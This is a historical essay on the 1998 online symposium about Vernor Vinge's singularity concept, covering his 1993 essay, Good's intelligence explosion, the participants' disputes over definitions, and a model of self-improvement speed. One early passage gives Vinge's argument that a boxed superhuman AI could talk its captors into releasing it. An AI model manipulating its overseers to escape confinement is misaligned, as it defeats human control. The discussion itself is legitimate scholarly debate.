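# The 1998 Online Symposium on Vernor Vinge's Singularity Concept

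## Vinge's claim and how the 1998 exchange was organised

The 1998 online symposium on Vernor Vinge's singularity concept was a written debate about whether technology would soon produce minds more intelligent than any human, and what would follow if it did. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, had spoken on the subject since the 1980s. He thought that such minds would probably arrive within a few decades and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event "the singularity". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the idea. Thirteen of them wrote comments, Vinge replied to each, and the argument continued on a public mailing list for two weeks in September.

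### The 1993 essay

Most of the critics knew the claim in the form Vinge (1993) gave it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He wrote the essay, now better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. It opens by predicting that within thirty years people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that "[s]hortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge knew that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence (AI) had been promising something similar for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

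He saw four ways it might happen. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so the routes are less independent than this suggests.

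Vinge also based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He reported that specialists at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been short by a factor of ten billion. Counting ten to forty years from 1992 gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range, although he does not say he calculated it that way. He conceded that if the second minority was right, the singularity might never come. He also expected the software to be difficult, with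 many false starts, so that machines would become self-aware only after their hardware had clearly overtaken the brain.

Vinge expected progress to accelerate sharply once superhuman minds were directing it, because they could run simulations faster than humans can. Those minds would presumably create still more intelligent ones, at shorter intervals. The triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that", and could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind. By then, he wrote, "We will be in the Post-Human era."

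Critics made this passage a main target in 1998, though it is worded more loosely than a forecast. Vinge places the new era within a month or two, so the critics were entitled to ask him why, but he does not calculate how long the transition takes, and nothing in the essay would support such a calculation.

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible at all, it could not be prevented. Every advance in automation gives an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that outlaws the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge thought confinement would fail, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's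 thinking would take about half a minute on the captors' clock, and over some years of such thinking the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to his release. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine would not help either, because they would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and was not sure it was the worst. He thought people would have some influence, because they would start the process and could try to do so under better conditions, though he admitted that perhaps nobody would know in advance which conditions were better.

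### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a runaway was older than Vinge's essay. He credits it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has three steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
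3. The better machines could in turn design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

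The second step follows almost directly from the definition, but the third needs the further assumption that improving a machine gets harder more slowly than the designers get better. Much of the disagreement in 1998 was ultimately about whether that assumption is reasonable.

Good and Vinge also differed in mood. Good begins his paper by stating that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. Vinge thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

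### The vocabulary of the debate

The participants took several terms for granted. They used "superintelligence" and "superhuman intelligence" to mean much the same thing, an intellect well beyond the human level. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, like the prisoner among slow captors, from strong superhumanity, a mind of better quality, whatever its speed. To show that speed alone does not produce the strong kind, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of canine life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He clearly doubted it, unless someone rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that much speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about the strong kind.

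An "upload" is a human mind copied into a computer and run there. In *Singularity*, a message to the discussion list, Vinge (1998) observed that uploading avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But in its most conservative form, uploading yields only weak superhumanity, in which the copy thinks faster but is otherwise the same person.

"Intelligence amplification", or IA, means raising human intelligence by linking people with machines rather than building a separate artificial mind. Vinge argued in his essay that IA was probably the easier approach, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. The projects he recommended included opening some chess tournaments to teams of humans and computers.

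The participants used "nanotechnology" to mean manufacturing with molecular precision by machines of molecular size. It mattered to the debate because it seemed likely to bring both enormous computing power and very rapid changes to the physical world. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The participants often applied the name to computing performance generally, with a doubling time of eighteen months to two years.

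A "hard takeoff" is a very fast transition to a world shaped by superhuman intelligence, perhaps taking days or less, while a "soft takeoff" is a slow one that might last as long as a century.

### How the exchange worked

Hanson held the debate among the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists that formed around the magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s and later around the Extropy Institute. They wanted to use science to lengthen life, raise intelligence and remove other biological limits on humans, a programme now usually called transhumanism. Their mailing list was open to anyone. The singularity was a familiar but awkward topic there. The announcement in Extropy Online, the group's web magazine, quotes a description of the singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

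In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that Vinge's idea had been the topic of thousands of conversations, but that they ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on any one point long enough to examine it critically. His remedy was to focus the discussion on one author's version of the claim and have that author respond. When a list member asked whether his students could take part, Hanson replied that they could, since the list was open, but that he wanted a deeper critical discussion than usual, not a "meet the author" session.

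The comments came first. Hanson (1998), in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, told the list on 17 August that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's singularity writings, and that the thirteen he had received were already online. The 34 names include his own, so twelve other people had responded. In alphabetical order, with their occupations at the time, the thirteen were:

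- Gregory Benford, physicist and science fiction novelist
- Nick Bostrom, philosopher, then a doctoral student in London
- David Brin, science fiction novelist with a scientific training, and author of *The Transparent Society*
- Damien Broderick, Australian novelist and critic, who had published a book on the singularity, *The Spike*, in 1997
- Alexander Chislenko, software researcher, at work on a model of an economy of trading agents
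- Robin Hanson, economist, then a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley
- Peter McCluskey, contributor to the Extropians list
- Max More, philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement
- Michael Nielsen, physicist at the California Institute of Technology, working on quantum information
- Mitchell Porter, Australian transhumanist and contributor to the list
- Anders Sandberg, Swedish graduate student in computational neuroscience
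- Damien R. Sullivan, contributor to the list, where his comment first appeared
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, self-taught writer on AI, who called himself a cognitive engineer

The distinguished people who did not write included Good, Moravec, Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the biologist Gunther Stent. Vinge had used Stent's prediction that progress would end as the main alternative to his own. Without Varian and De Long, Hanson was the only economist in a debate partly about economic growth, and several people whose work Vinge had drawn on never said whether he had used it well. Most of those who did write were novelists or people already active in transhumanist circles.

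This may explain a difference that Vinge noticed in his replies. His earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind. These critics more often accepted that it was possible, but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, which he liked to illustrate with a goldfish trying to understand people. He answered all thirteen in turn, some in a few lines and others at length. He also warned that his conjectures were not consistent with one another, and restated in two points the claim from which they all started.

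For the open discussion that followed, Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message on the list with "singularity" in its subject line. He also passed on Vinge's warning that university work would probably make his replies slow or brief. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked participants to concentrate on a few central issues, make clear early on which claims they were debating, and offer evidence and analysis rather than just declare their beliefs. He said he would be both editor and participant, and would try to mark which role he was speaking in. He had a position of his own to defend, as *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a paper he had published that June on what explosive economic growth would require.

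The arrangement ran into trouble within a week, because Hanson had wanted Vinge to flesh out and defend his claims and Vinge was mostly absent. Yudkowsky (1998) objected on 11 September that Vinge was busy and that a coherent analysis by one of Vinge's supporters ought to count too. He argued that an author need only defend the points on which his supporters get stuck or give unsatisfactory answers. Hanson did not think that Yudkowsky's analysis, with its unusual assumptions, could stand in for what Vinge probably meant. Yudkowsky's rule would have kept the argument moving, but it would also have let the claim under examination change with each new defender, which Hanson had set up the exchange to prevent.

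The records differ slightly on when the discussion ended. Hanson gave its dates as 6 to 20 September 1998 on his introductory page, but set the last day as the 19th in his notices to the list. In his closing message of Monday 21 September, he wrote that the official discussion had ended on Saturday night, the 19th. Time zones may explain some of the confusion, because the last published message is dated 20 September, but Porter sent it from Australia when it was still the 19th in California.

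Extropy Online published the thirteen comments with Vinge's replies and a selection of messages from the list. The selection (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen messages from eight people. Two of them, Hal Finney and Michael Lorrey, had not written formal comments. It includes two messages from Vinge, which Hanson forwarded for him.

A shorter version of the symposium appeared in print fifteen years later. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) takes up some twenty pages of *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology that More edited with Natasha Vita-More. The chapter keeps eight of the commentators: Brin, Broderick, Bostrom, Chislenko, Hanson, More, Nielsen and Sandberg. It omits Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky, the commentator who welcomed the singularity most warmly. It also seems to omit Vinge's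 replies, since the abstract describes only the eight comments and a library record lists only those eight commentators as authors.

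## What the participants meant by "singularity"

Hanson had limited the exchange to Vinge's version of the claim, but the commentators disagreed about what Vinge was claiming. Some took "singularity" to mean the arrival of minds more intelligent than humans. Others took it to mean a burst of extremely fast change, or a date beyond which nobody can foresee anything. Yudkowsky defined it as runaway positive feedback, in which intelligent minds build still more intelligent ones. An argument that refutes the claim in one of these senses may not refute it in the others, so it matters which sense Vinge's argument depended on.

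### Separating the claims

Bostrom thought "singularity" had at least three distinct meanings: extremely fast technological development ("Verticality"), the creation of minds well beyond the human level ("Superintelligence"), and a future about which people can know almost nothing in advance ("Unpredictability"). He read Vinge as believing all three, but could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and change was very fast, but the results were predictable, he did not know whether to say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that the participants would not talk past one another.

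Defining the singularity by a vertical curve also requires saying what is rising. Chislenko observed that forecasters had plotted population, energy use, expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed, each time choosing the curve that was about to peak. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge agreed that the choice of curve followed fashion, but he still thought computer hardware deserved special attention because it had a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence.

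Broderick reported another set of three meanings, which Sandberg had proposed earlier. In the "transcension", people change by augmentation or uploading into something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" is when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow. The "wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Broderick noticed that the wall looks rather like the transcension, but put this down to human ignorance. People may be unable to predict a future even if no one in it has been transformed.

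The inflexion point fits badly with the other two because it belongs to an S-shaped curve, which levels off. In the simplest such curve, the logistic, growth is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the present level and *K* is the ceiling. Growth is fastest when *x* reaches half of *K*, then slows. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a record of accelerating progress could belong to either.

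Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three versions because its size tends to end discussion and make people feel helpless. Yet a definition he wrote, reproduced by the news site Nanotechnology Now, combines versions he had separated. It says that development "accelerates enormously", so that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond that time. Since even Sandberg combined them when he needed a single sentence, it is not surprising that others did too.

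Nielsen started from an interview in which Vinge had described the end of the human era, and concluded that the idea needed three hypotheses:

- Dominant AI: within a few decades, AIs take over every area of life in which human superiority has been important.
- Incomprehensibility: if that happens, people cannot make predictions beyond that point.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible anything that the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in trying to predict.

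He doubted the first and thought the other two far too pessimistic. He also took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", which changes the claim slightly. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) distinguishes the two ideas. He calls a system unpredictable if people cannot say precisely and consistently what it will do, even when they know its goals. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win but could not say which moves it would make. A chess master might still follow the reasons for a move after seeing it. If nobody could, the move would be incomprehensible as well.

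### Vinge's two points

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two statements:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence appears to be a plausible eventuality.
2. Once such intelligence exists, progress would take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances were.

Neither point includes verticality, which he told Bostrom was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He also did not say that machines would dominate people, or that nothing at all could be known. The second point is more about understanding than prediction. It compares the future with the past, so it could be true even if people still understood a good deal.

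| Claim | Bostrom | Sandberg, as Broderick reports him | Nielsen | Vinge's two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds well beyond the human level exist | Superintelligence | Implied by transcension | Assumed throughout | Point 1, as a plausible eventuality |
| Change becomes extremely fast | Verticality | – | – | A side effect |
| Nobody can foresee or understand what follows | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Incomprehensibility | Point 2, in a milder form |
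| People turn into something else | – | Transcension | – | – |
| Machines take over | – | – | Dominant AI | – |
| Progress passes its fastest point and slows | – | Inflexion point | – | – |
| Forecasting is pointless | – | A danger of believing in transcension | Defeatism | – |

Few of these claims imply one another. Dominant AI requires machines that outdo people, but such machines might not want to take over. Transcension, as Sandberg described it, implies a prediction horizon because its result is unknowable by definition, but there could be a prediction horizon without transcension.

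Verticality has a more limited effect on foresight. Forecasters who can foresee the next ten major inventions can see fifty years ahead if one comes every five years, but only ten months ahead if one comes every month. They see less far in calendar time, although no single invention has become harder to understand. Someone who finds the future opaque only because it is arriving quickly has therefore not given a reason for Vinge's second point.

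Vinge used "singularity" to mean a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He had borrowed the word from general relativity, which presumably got it from mathematics. The word suggests infinity, but he told Benford, Broderick and McCluskey in turn that he did not claim anything would become infinite.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, gave the mathematical sense more exactly, as a place where some regularity property is lost. The function 1/*x* has a singularity at zero because it grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. The absolute value of *x*, whose graph is a V, also has a singularity at zero. The V is a much better picture of what Vinge meant, because the function stays finite but the graph has a corner, and the slope on one side can't be used to predict the slope on the other.

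The word has an older use that fits less well. *What is the Singularity?*, an explanatory page from the futurist group Transpolitica, quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", such as the point where a rock sits balanced on a mountainside. Prediction fails there because an imperceptible nudge decides which valley the rock rolls into, but an observer could still describe both valleys beforehand. In Vinge's case, prediction fails because of the minds that make the future, and in the strong form of his claim an observer could not even describe the possibilities.

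The restatement made the idea easier to accept. Hanson wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, after Vinge had repeated the two points to the list, Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" in one of the selected messages by Finney and colleagues. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's views on speed were not part of the concept. This summary is a little unfair, since a change can be big without being hard to understand. But Vinge gave no test for when progress has become *qualitatively* less understandable, so it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against his claim.

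Yudkowsky agreed that something was missing, telling Hanson that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until someone added a specific model and assumptions that others could challenge. He was less concerned about whose definition they used, because he thought Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it. Hanson replied that he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people", and Yudkowsky answered that he was asking about Earth's singularity. Bostrom's question had shown, however, that the participants might not all have the same future event in mind, which weakens Yudkowsky's answer.

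### "Horizon" against "singularity"

Several participants wanted a different word. McCluskey thought the idea did some good because it moved ordinary people from expecting straight-line progress to expecting an S-shaped curve. But he thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a square wave, which jumps instantly from one level to another. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead.

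Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of his term. He liked "the transcendence", though he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. McCluskey's other candidate, "transcension", also had an unwelcome association, because Sandberg already used it for the version of the singularity that he thought most likely to stop people thinking. More, who expected progress to accelerate without any sudden break, offered "a Surge, not a Singularity", but his phrase described a different forecast and was not a new name for Vinge's.

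Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer, many possible points of entry, and a position that always moves. He no longer expected a single event after which development would speed up infinitely or break off unpredictably. He wrote that most people already had no useful model of how civilisation was developing, so for them the singularity had arrived.

Lorrey went further in a 16 September reply to Hanson, arguing that the singularity is the horizon of a person's vision of the future, and so is "ALWAYS in the future". As people approach it, technology amplifies their intelligence, and they can imagine more of what lies ahead. They keep calling themselves human and reserve "superhuman" for whatever is still out of reach. He thought some people alive in 1998 would find the internet culture of the list superhumanly incomprehensible, so from their point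 of view its members were already past the singularity.

The argument depends on the observer improving as fast as the world does. Someone who does not improve can be left behind, and Lorrey himself expected this to happen to anyone too many software generations out of date. In his formal comment, Sullivan likewise granted that anyone who stands still will find progress bewildering, and gave the example of a chimpanzee watching early humans drive its kind to extinction. But he found it implausible that the people causing the change, or those eagerly following it, would also lose track of it.

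On 19 September Vinge conceded that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", and one of his two main reasons was the size of the change. The human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate earlier technological horizons, but this change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

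Vinge's other objection to "horizon" concerned identity. A person who walks towards a horizon is still the same person on arrival, but he doubted that this would hold if the change was large or fast enough. He compared such a change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. He thought "horizon" was the wrong word for so great a change, even though the child encompasses the embryo and could be called an enhanced version of it. He also imagined distributed computer systems in which some of the shifting processes were at least as powerful as a human. He expected the notion of a persistent self to become strange in such systems, which made it hard to see the process as "us" moving along to better things. He allowed that "horizon" had the one advantage of suggesting that change is ongoing.

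The embryo shows that continuous growth can produce something for which the word "enhanced" is too weak. It is less useful for judging what the change would be like for people, because an embryo has no view of the future to lose. Chislenko had also anticipated the worry about identity. He called transformation beyond recognition "death forward", and proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. Someone who can do that has less reason to insist on the word "singularity", which will probably seem apt to anyone else even if the transition is slow. The apparent dispute about terminology was therefore partly a disagreement about what it takes for a person to survive.

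"Event horizon" and "singularity" also mean different things in physics. No signal from inside a black hole's event horizon can reach an outside observer, but general relativity still describes what happens to an object that crosses the horizon. The theory breaks down at or near the singularity. By analogy, Lorrey and Chislenko were describing a limit on what observers can see, while Vinge was describing a point where the model fails. Later usage has blurred this difference. Yudkowsky divided opinion into three "schools", linking accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion with Good, and the "event horizon" with Vinge, who had told the list why he did not want that metaphor.

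### Three hard cases

Bostrom raised the possibility of superintelligence in a world that stays predictable, and Vinge's writings differ on whether this would count as a singularity. In his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, which would mean that the singularity had happened and he had been wrong about its consequences. But in his 2005 slides, he described a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". By that description, a predictable world would not have gone through a singularity. The 1993 definition seems more useful because it leaves his claim about understanding open to refutation. If unpredictability were part of the definition, no singularity could turn out to be predictable, and his claim would be true by definition.

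Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology but no minds above the human level. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but did not think there would be a singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain hugely difficult and nanotechnology would take several years to reach the point of making most things. Vinge agreed, and expected progress in such a world to level off as the tools and design problems became too complex.

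Vinge had also used this to distinguish his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had earlier used the word "singularity" when discussing ever-accelerating technology. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and wrote that without superhuman minds there would only be "a glut of technical riches", so acceleration alone would not be a singularity in his sense. Bostrom also considered the reverse case, superintelligence without nanotechnology. Nobody would then turn the Earth into a giant computer within days, but he thought there might still be a singularity, especially if one counts thought and experience among the important features of the world.

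In a message of 13 September, also among the selected posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence already existed as firms and markets. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* has a region of space called the High Beyond, where physical conditions allow closer links between minds and hence more complex organisations. Sullivan rewrote a description of it, replacing "the High Beyond" with "the West" and the physics with trust and reliable contracts. Most of the description still held. In both places, individuals are much like those elsewhere but better organised, and they make things that others cannot copy even when they understand them.

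His examples included companies in Silicon Valley, which form, dissolve and recombine, and the huge organisation that formed to send people to the Moon and broke up when nobody would support it any longer. People already told him that no single person fully understood a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A chief executive is an ordinary human whose decisions draw on far more prior processing than one mind could do. He thought linking brains directly would be revolutionary for individuals but would mostly make organisations more efficient. In his view, the singularity had already happened, or people were living in it, as far as superhuman beings and accomplishments were concerned.

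Vinge could not easily dismiss this. In his replies, he had suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human, with an extraordinarily complicated society of lesser agents working beneath it, which is close to a description of a chief executive and a company. He had also attached an essay that used the business corporation as a model for minds after the singularity. He told the list that he now found the "Metaman" scenario, in which people and their machines grow together into a single superorganism, much more plausible than before, and he recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference who thought this had happened centuries ago.

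There are still sound reasons not to count firms. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outdo any person at every kind of intellectual work. A firm easily surpasses any individual at work it can divide up, such as designing an airliner, but on a problem that one person has to work through whole, it can do little better than give the job to its ablest employee. Firms also don't clearly satisfy Vinge's second point. Nobody understands the whole of a 747, but for each part, someone can explain it to a patient outsider.

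Sullivan's case shows that "superhuman intelligence" needs a more careful definition than Vinge gave it. If the phrase covers any system that achieves more than one mind could, its arrival is compatible with centuries of fairly ordinary economic growth. Sullivan also described an even odder possibility, in which humans dissolve into what he called a soup of thinking abilities, about which no novelist could write a story, while national output rises only modestly.

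Later writers have mostly narrowed the term or set it aside. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) takes the singularity to be a "fundamental discontinuity in human history" that follows rapidly accelerating growth in the intelligence of artificial agents, and Sullivan's firms meet neither condition. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defended three specific claims about AI, but first listed things they were not claiming, because people associate the word with so many other claims. The 1998 proposals to rename the concept came too late. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the idea of a coming technological singularity had been widely popularised, starting with Vinge's essay.

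### The comparison with religion

Brin placed the idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. Most such hopes had relied on prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. In the last century, he wrote, "techno-transcendentalism" had added knowledge and skill as another means of transcendence. His examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists, enthusiasts who promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter, and advocates of space colonies. He noted that such hopes often came with contempt for contemporary society. Broderick thought it a pity that Vinge's dates fell so close to those of the superstitious, and asked whether the whole idea might be a cargo-cult delusion. More found in it "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and thought its attraction was the very reason to examine it critically.

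None of them treated the resemblance as a refutation. Broderick argued that science might deliver what religions had only preached. Brin believed a singularity was highly likely, and his stated reason was that "[t]he alternative is simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that people needed a rapid increase in wisdom to survive. This is a good reason to want such an increase, but it does not make one more probable. His own history of transcendental hopes should have made him suspicious of this kind of reasoning.

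Yudkowsky was the easiest target for the sceptics because his comment spoke of a "Final Dawn" and declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity rather than to humanity. On 18 September he answered with a parody in the style of the King James Bible, another of the posts by Finney and colleagues. In it, each observer sees the singularity according to his profession. Vinge the mathematician finds self-reference and the breakdown of models. Hanson the economist finds rapid but knowable change, like earlier revolutions, and Yudkowsky the cognitive engineer exalts intelligence above all else. The "watchers of memes" recognise one more apocalypse story and grow suspicious. The parody has a fair point, since the sceptics also had professional habits of thought, including a tendency to see religions everywhere.

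Vinge told Brin that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted some inner need, and that any thinker who denies having an internal bias is at least self-deceiving. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment, and took that as a reason to examine its conclusions more carefully. He observed that this combination of claims had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not the claims were true. But he added that sometimes both are true, so one has to compare the scenarios with events as they unfold.

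If the charge is right, and people with Vinge's interests would find the singularity convincing whether or not it was coming, their conviction is no evidence either way. It therefore seems right for an outsider to give their confidence no weight and judge the arguments, which are no worse for having attractive conclusions. The charge weakens the case most where it rests on personal judgement, as Vinge's estimates of dates and speed largely did.

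Brin's history is a different kind of evidence because it is a track record. If most predictions of technological salvation have failed, that is some reason to doubt the next one. But nuclear power stations do work, even though the promise of almost free energy failed. By analogy, Brin's examples give more reason to doubt the timing and benefits of superhuman intelligence than to doubt that anyone could create it. Vinge promised no benefits in his two points. When Brin listed "some form of 'singularity'" as the hopeful alternative to self-destruction or retreat, Vinge replied that his own version was more limited and did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect.

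## Do smarter minds make still smarter minds ever faster?

Vinge left speed out of his two points, but he expected the change to be very fast. He took two premises from Good, that people can build a mind that designs minds better than they do, and that this mind can design an even better one. Runaway improvement also requires a third premise, that each round takes less time than the one before.

Most participants accepted that the first premise would come true, at least eventually. The explosion depends on the third premise, because if each improvement took longer than the last, minds would keep getting better but more and more slowly.

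### Vinge's argument from simulation

Vinge defended the third premise with an analogy. Before there were people, life adapted by natural selection, which he called a kind of simulation that "proceeded as one with the real world". A species could test a new kind of wing only by growing it. People can ask "what if?" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought machines able to run such simulations faster than brains would bring another acceleration of this kind, which might look like Bostrom's verticality compared with the human phase. He also imagined one or two phases beyond that, but called this "a frail and indefensible conjecture".

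Vinge's analogy supports a single jump in the pace of progress better than it supports continuing acceleration. In each of his transitions, a faster way of testing ideas replaces a slower one, and progress could then settle at the new pace. The 1993 essay separately adds the idea that smarter minds would make still smarter ones, ever faster, and remarks that there seems to be no reason against it. That left the critics to find a reason, and several thought they had one.

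On 7 September Hanson reduced the analogy to a testable claim, that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Computers had also become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress, he noted. Even if the claim was true, Vinge's timing would still need an argument about how much progress speeds up for a given increase in processor speed.

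Finney replied that Hanson had oversimplified the relationship. Machine simulations can be larger and more detailed than anything a person can imagine, as well as faster, and he thought there was presumably a threshold below which they make little difference. He also compared the total computing power of the world's machines with that of its brains. If machines came to have thousands or millions of times more computing power than brains, and equally good methods, he thought the world's ability to solve problems might plausibly grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

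Hanson's first problem shows only that factors besides processor speed can raise the rate of progress, which is consistent with Vinge's argument. The second is more serious, because by 1998 computers already did much of the simulating. A likely explanation is that simulation is only part of research. If it takes up half the time on a project, making it instantaneous will only double the project's speed. Large effects would then occur only once machines did nearly all the work, which fits Finney's threshold but does not show how far away it is.

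### The engineer who makes himself 1% smarter

In his formal comment, Hanson described a scenario he thought some people had in mind. A single engineer works on redesigning himself to be 1% smarter. Intelligence multiplies his productivity, so he can do many mental tasks in less time with the same resources. Adding another 1% stays equally hard as he improves. On these assumptions, his intelligence would reach infinity within a finite time.

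Hanson gave no equations, but a simple reconstruction shows how much depends on the assumed difficulty of improving intelligence. Let *q* be the engineer's intelligence, measured by how fast he works, with a starting value of 1. Suppose the next 1% improvement in *q* would take the original engineer *Tq*ᵇ months, where *T* is the length of the first step and *b* measures how quickly the task gets harder as *q* rises. The improved engineer works *q* times as fast, so the step takes him *Tq*ᵇ⁻¹ months.

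If *b* is zero and *T* is one month, the first step takes a month, the second 1/1.01 of a month, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 1/1.01), which is 101 months. Other values of *b* give quite different futures:

| *b* | What happens to the steps | Result when *T* is one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They shorten as fast as *q* rises | Infinitely many steps in 101 months |
| 0.5 | They shorten more slowly | Infinitely many steps in about 201 months |
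| 0.9 | They barely shorten | Infinitely many steps in about 84 years |
| 1 | They stay the same length | *q* doubles every 70 months, indefinitely |
| 2 | They lengthen in proportion to *q* | *q* grows by the same fixed amount each month |

Physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinity, so the infinities aren't literal predictions. The useful result is the dividing line at *b* = 1, where the task gets harder exactly as fast as the engineer gets better. Below 1, growth accelerates until something outside the model intervenes. At 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, its percentage rate falls. *T* affects the speed of growth but not which of these patterns it follows.

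This sets a high standard for the critics. Evidence that self-improvement gets harder shows only that *b* is greater than zero, but Hanson needed *b* to be at least 1 to rule out a runaway.

### Does the work get harder?

Hanson thought that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and although students also learn how to learn, the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers become more productive with experience, but typically at a slowing rate that follows a power law. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the twentieth century, which Hanson attributed to better ways of thinking and teaching, but the rise had been steady rather than accelerating. Computers had also been making engineers more capable for decades without accelerating Moore's law, which Hanson explained by noting that their design tasks had become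 harder.

Some of these cases are better tests than others. A worker who has learned to assemble a part quickly has not become better at learning, and a student cannot rebuild the brain that does the learning, so both cases lack most of the feedback that the argument is about. Rising IQ scores might involve some feedback, if brighter people invent better teaching, but each round takes a generation. Chip design is a much better test, because engineers design each generation of chips on computers built from earlier ones. If nothing else was increasing, steady doubling would suggest that the task was getting harder about as fast as the engineers and their tools improved. But the industry was also hiring more engineers, so the doubling is inconclusive without figures for how many.

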